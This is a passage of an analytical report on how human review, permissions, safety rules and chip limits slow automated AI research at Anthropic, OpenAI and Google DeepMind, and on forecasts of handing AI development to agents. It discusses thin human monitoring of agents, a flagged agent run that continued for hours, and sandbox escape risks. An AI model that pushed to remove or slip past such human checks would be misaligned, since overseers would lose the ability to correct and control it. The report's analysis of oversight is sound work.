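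Finding better methods requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in methods, so a 2-fold to 3-fold gain requires a 4-fold to 9-fold increase in labour. Cotra suggests that researchers may now need to be about 10 times as productive to sustain the faster pace, because the easier discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up.

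This is close to the 12-fold gain that staff informally report. On Cotra's assumptions, a 12-fold gain would speed up improvement in methods by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, and total progress by a factor of (3.5 + 1) / 2, or about 2.2. That is near METR's estimate even before allowing for harder discoveries or friction.

The match is only limited evidence because the reported gains are so uncertain. A 1.6-fold gain in labour, the outside estimate for research engineering before Mythos, would make total progress only about 1.13 times as fast. Choosing a different estimate of the labour gain could easily change the predicted speed of progress more than friction does.

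The compute used for experiments may also have grown faster than before, since METR ruled out faster growth only in the compute used to train models. Tadepalli (2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*) argues that companies have a strong incentive to give researchers more chips as they become more productive. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone raises the pace by 46%, while doubling both labour and chips doubles it. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra chips would bring AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%.

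His argument depends on how much Anthropic increased its experiment compute, which the company has not published. It also connects the size of the frictions to the dispute over whether labour or compute limits research. If added compute caused much of the faster progress, agents contributed less to it than METR thinks, and more of their extra output was wasted for some reason.

The same formulas give a rough estimate of how much faster models might improve if friction were removed. Suppose that faster reviews and fewer permission requests let staff and agents do 50% more useful research with the same chips. Methods would then improve about 1.25 times as fast (1.5^0.55). In Cotra's example, methods now account for three quarters of progress, so the models would improve about 19% faster. If useful research doubled, they would improve about 35% faster.

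The 50% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. But if these formulas are roughly right, a friction can waste a large part of what agents do and have only a moderate effect on the models. A pause in training is different because it directly stops the models from improving, and so is a rule that leaves chips idle.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

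About 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it looks, because it doesn't measure how much time people spent. A change counts the same whether a person wrote one sentence of guidance for five hours of agent work or wrote most of the change themselves. The figure also combines changes that the agent couldn't finish alone, which reflect a capability limit, with changes that company rules assigned to a person, which reflect a friction.

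A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded more optimistic about AI's contribution. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If discoveries are getting harder, AI may do a growing share of the work needed just to keep progress steady. The company could also release models more often without making each year's total improvement larger. Or its research may have sped up during the autumn, after the period its October report covered. The interview remark came without figures, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

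Google's internal rules may not explain the whole difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic may have had better coding agents or found more uses for them, and the two companies measure capabilities with different indexes. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold acceleration, depending on the analysis. Still, Google DeepMind's experience shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without its models improving faster.

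OpenAI is more cautious about what its activity figures mean. The record number of experiments per person in August, for example, came after its computing power had grown. A company that doubled its chips and ran 50% more experiments of the same size would be getting fewer experiments from each chip. OpenAI didn't publish how much its chip supply grew or how large the experiments were, so outsiders can't correct for this.

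The record also came in the month OpenAI restricted research on Astra, so a count like this can't reveal a friction that pushes researchers towards less valuable experiments.

OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents wrote. The company expects overall research progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity, because the steps hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and chips may become a tighter limit.

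OpenAI's September report does not measure how fast its models improve. On the public Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record of 174 about two and a half months later, according to two Epoch AI posts from November 2026. The best score has risen by an average of about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate that would have added about 3 points in that time instead of 5. Two models are too few to establish an acceleration, and the scores don't show what would have caused one.

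### Measuring friction directly

To measure friction, companies would need to follow individual research projects instead of comparing totals. Chen and Stratton could trace the review delay at ordinary companies because they had a record of when each piece of work arrived, waited and finished. AI companies could keep similar records of experiments, showing when an agent was working, when a person was deciding, and when the work was waiting for review, permission, chips or a safety decision.

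The company would then have to work out which waits delayed the result. Suppose an experiment waits 14 hours for review and then 26 hours for chips. If it could queue for chips during the review, it would wait 26 hours instead of 40. But if no chips would have been free until the 40th hour anyway, a faster review would save no time. Adding up the hours in each queue would not show which case applies.

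A company could separate friction from the AI's own faults by sending comparable work by agents and by its best engineers through the same process. If an expert's change waits 10 hours and an agent's waits 14, roughly 10 hours come from the process. The other 4 come from problems in the agent's work or from reviewers' distrust of it. Hiding who wrote each change would help separate these two causes, as long as reviewers couldn't recognise the agent's style.

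A company could run a trial to measure how much a rule slows research. It might choose half its teams at random, let automated reviewers approve their low-risk code for two months, and compare how long the two groups take to answer research questions. It would also have to check for faults afterwards, because a team can finish sooner by skipping useful checks. Similar trials could compare rules for sharing chips, with each group's total supply kept the same.

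The time taken to reach an answer would be much easier to measure than the effect on the models. Suppose the company counted ideas that improved a model and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. If these ideas arrive independently at random, the comparison group would need to produce about 430 of them. At one a day, that would take 14 months, and by then the agents would be very different.

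Companies would also have to track the other causes of slow progress. They could use figures on experiment compute to test Tadepalli's argument, and figures on how much labour and computing each new improvement takes to see whether discoveries were getting harder to make. Kwa wants companies to measure the quality and usefulness of code as well as its volume. Anthropic already has estimates of how fast its methods are improving, and METR saw them but could not publish them.

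## Whether the frictions will last

An AI company can remove most of its own frictions, and it gains more from removing the remaining ones as it automates more of its research. Anyone who expects friction to slow AI research for long has to answer this objection.

Suppose a project includes a five-hour wait for a person's approval, and agents keep shortening everything else:

| Time for the rest of the project | Total with the approval | Speed-up from dropping the approval |
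|---|---|---|
| 95 hours | 100 hours | 1.05-fold |
| 45 hours | 50 hours | 1.11-fold |
| 15 hours | 20 hours | 1.33-fold |
| 5 hours | 10 hours | 2-fold |

The approval takes five hours in every row, but removing it barely changes the pace in the first row and doubles it in the last. Pistillo and colleagues expect this effect to drive handoff, and they expect competition to strengthen it. They cite Anthropic's expectation that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could grow into "a durable lead".

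The table shows only how much the approval slows the work. When agents do everything else, the approval may also be a person's last chance to catch a fault, so its value can rise along with the slowdown. Faults can also accumulate. Clark imagines an alignment technique, a method for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, that is 99.9% accurate and has to work again for each new generation of models. Its accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations (0.999⁵⁰) and about 61% after 500. A company that worries about such losses has a reason to keep some human checks even when they are its slowest step.

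### Apollo Research's forecast

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research divide handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They consider handoff complete once agents have the ability and the authority to develop their own successors without human direction, review or approval. They write that AI companies expect to reach this point between 2027 and 2028.

The evidence of automation is strongest for carrying out tasks. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. But in August, people still made the decisions in most of the company's research and development, so agents have taken over coding much more fully than research.

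The evidence on review is harder to interpret. People at Anthropic and OpenAI read less than 0.01% of what agents do, but this figure comes from monitoring for misbehaviour and doesn't show how many code changes or experimental results people check. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that public data on review cover little beyond such monitoring. Even without a change in policy, the share would halve if people kept reading 50 transcripts a week while the number agents produce doubled.

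Decision-making has changed the least. The main sign of change is that the share of Anthropic's work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August.

If that share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the rest of the rise could be very fast. The odds, s / (1 − s) for a share s, grow by a constant factor in each period on such a curve. They rose about 35-fold in six months, from about 0.01 to 0.35. Another 35-fold rise would bring Claude's share to about 92% by February 2027. But two points can't establish the shape of a curve. Even at 100%, a person would still supervise and approve Claude's work.

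A company-wide average can also hide a line of research that agents already run from end to end. Suppose each line has ten tasks and agents lead 26% of all tasks. If those tasks were spread at random, agents would lead all ten in only about one line in 700,000. If they were concentrated in as few lines as possible, agents could lead every task in about a quarter of all lines. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to flag every line of research in which agents lead all the tasks.

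The dates in the forecast come mainly from Clark and OpenAI, and neither predicts that people will give up control by then. Clark, who gives a 30% chance for 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, argues mostly from public benchmarks, which measure what AI can do. OpenAI plans for its automated researcher of March 2028 to work "under human supervision", so it could meet this goal while handoff remained incomplete.

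Complete handoff requires an AI capable of it and a company that allows it. If Clark's 60% is right, and there is an even chance that a company with such a system would hand over every remaining decision in time, the chance of complete handoff by the end of 2028 is 30%. The even chance is an assumption, but any figure below 100% would make complete handoff less than 60% likely.

OpenAI did reach its previous target on time. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The following month, its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. A company can evidently announce such a milestone well before its agents are reliable.

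Anthropic's June essay describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. AI progress may stall, AI may build its own successors, or AI may keep making staff more productive while people control the direction. Anthropic sees itself on the third path, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Companies could still lose control of decisions they formally keep. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole on the difference between formal and real authority. The person entitled to decide often accepts whatever a subordinate has prepared. If executives came to approve nearly everything agents proposed, handoff could be complete in practice by 2028 even though a person signed off on every large training run. The forecast would then be right about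 control, but large training runs would still be delayed while they waited for a signature.

### Cherny's steps

Boris Cherny's "Steps of AI Adoption", posted on July 16, 2026, describes a less complete endpoint. He places Anthropic between steps 3 and 4. According to Bodkin and colleagues, step 3 relies on automated reviews and controls on what agents receive as input, and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4 "the loop is fully closed". Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds to thousands run at a time, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Neither step includes a check that anyone understands the code.

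At step 4, Claude, instead of a person, decides when most agents start work, and this change is more important than the number of agents. The number doesn't show which step a company has reached. According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (2026), Cherny says that on some days he manages tens of thousands of agents at once, which is already more than his description of step 4 requires.

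Cherny's steps are good evidence that Anthropic wants to remove line-by-line code review and expects to succeed. They are weaker evidence about the other frictions, because they describe how a company writes software, not how it divides chips or approves a large training run. People still set the aims at step 4. Cherny also has an interest in the outcome, since his steps encourage companies to use agents like the one he built.

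### Company rules and laws

An AI company can change its rules for merging code without outside approval. Anthropic already lets agents approve changes to less critical code, and its managers could end human review of another codebase by moving it to a lower risk tier.

The internal changes with the clearest dates concern training systems rather than merging. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also began and ended its two-week training pause that summer. It didn't need anyone else's agreement for either change.

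The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lifted a barrier to automation when it authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of a diabetic patient's eyes and decides, without a doctor reading the images, whether the patient should see a specialist. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics and applied to the FDA on January 12, 2018. The FDA gave the application priority and authorised the software 89 days later, on April 11. A maker of such software generally needs the FDA's agreement again before a major change, whereas an AI company can give its research agents a new model whenever its own rules allow.

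Licensing laws can take much longer to change. California's Assembly Bill 890, introduced in February 2019 and signed in September 2020, allows experienced nurse practitioners to treat patients without a doctor's supervision. The state began certifying nurses for an intermediate stage in January 2023, and the first of them could practise fully independently from January 2026, almost seven years after the bill's introduction. A clinic that wanted AI to do work reserved for licensed staff could need a similar change in the law.

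OpenAI could act alone, while the maker of IDx-DR had to convince an agency with evidence from patients, and the nurses needed the agreement of a legislature, a governor and a licensing board. These examples are too different to show how many times faster companies are than governments.

Companies can also bring back restrictions more easily than legislatures can. OpenAI stopped its training service in a day, while a legislature that wanted to reverse the nursing law would have to pass another one. Lifting a restriction safely can take longer than imposing it. OpenAI's teams had to rebuild their workflows before training recovered. Internal frictions may therefore rise and fall with events instead of steadily disappearing as agents improve.

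### Pressure from outside

Security incidents have changed research practice the most. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Tighter limits on network traffic and access remained after the pause ended.

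The legal response has so far produced more demands and proposals than changes in research. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. Neither company has publicly attributed a new limit on research agents to the suit or the inquiry. A court order or settlement could impose a limit that the company's managers could not lift by themselves.

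Lawmakers are asking for more regulation. The sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Pistillo and colleagues list two federal bills from July, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would give cabinet secretaries emergency powers over AI. On November 16, a California agency recommended that the state require companies to report how far they have automated their research. These are proposals, and the reporting requirement would make handoff more visible without preventing it.

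Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could also affect whether its human approvals last. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company wrote in a November 2 filing that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research. It has not said which decisions. A company that tells investors it relies on such approvals takes a legal risk if it drops them without disclosing the change. But investors also want growth, so a duty to describe the risks accurately won't necessarily slow automation.

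#### The employees' statement

Staff at the AI companies have asked for the means to create a stronger outside limit. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28, 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures at first and 1,386 by November. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

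As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the statement doesn't call for a pause. It argues that no company or country can slow AI down alone. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, writing that a pause by one company would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer a general slowdown, but each would gain by continuing while its competitors slowed.

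OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. US Representative Josh Gottheimer also supported it and called for mandatory rules, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). None of these endorsements limits what agents may do inside a company. If governments agreed on an enforceable limit, companies could no longer remove every rule that slows them, and the main objection to the counter-case would be much weaker.

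### Who can remove each friction

The five frictions differ in who controls them and in what a company risks by removing them. The times below are rough estimates based on the cases described so far.

| Friction | Who can remove it | How quickly | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human code review | Engineering managers | Days, once automated reviewers are good enough | Missed faults, and code that no one on the staff understands |
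| Researchers' reluctance | Researchers and team leaders | At once for cheap experiments, possibly years for the largest runs | Wasted chips and misleading results |
| Access limits | Security teams | Minutes for one permission, weeks for a safer environment | Theft, hijacked agents and damage to shared systems |
| Company safety rules | Executives, and in some cases the board | Days to weeks, with a published justification if a legally required framework changes | Wide use of a model before anyone discovers how it misbehaves |
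| Competition for chips | Executives can change the shares but can't end the shortage | A day to reassign chips, months or longer to add many | Revenue from customers, or other teams' experiments |

Friction from code review is likely to shrink first. Anthropic has already automated much of its code review, and managers can extend the automation one codebase at a time. Reluctance to automate should fade for small experiments long before it does for the largest training runs.

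Safety could become a reason to remove people from some decisions. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An automated system with permission to stop the run could have ended it much sooner. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to finish. The company could assign more staff, but it would also be tempted to let AI handle most of the flags.

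Access limits and safety rules will probably last longer where they protect against risks that grow as agents become more capable, such as an agent escaping its sandbox. A company can loosen these rules quickly, but the July incidents showed that it may quickly have to tighten them again.

Competition for chips could grow as the other frictions shrink, because agents that no longer wait for reviewers or permissions will need more chips. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested in a September 2026 podcast interview that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than AI companies do today. Executives can decide which team gets the next thousand chips, but some other work will then have to wait.
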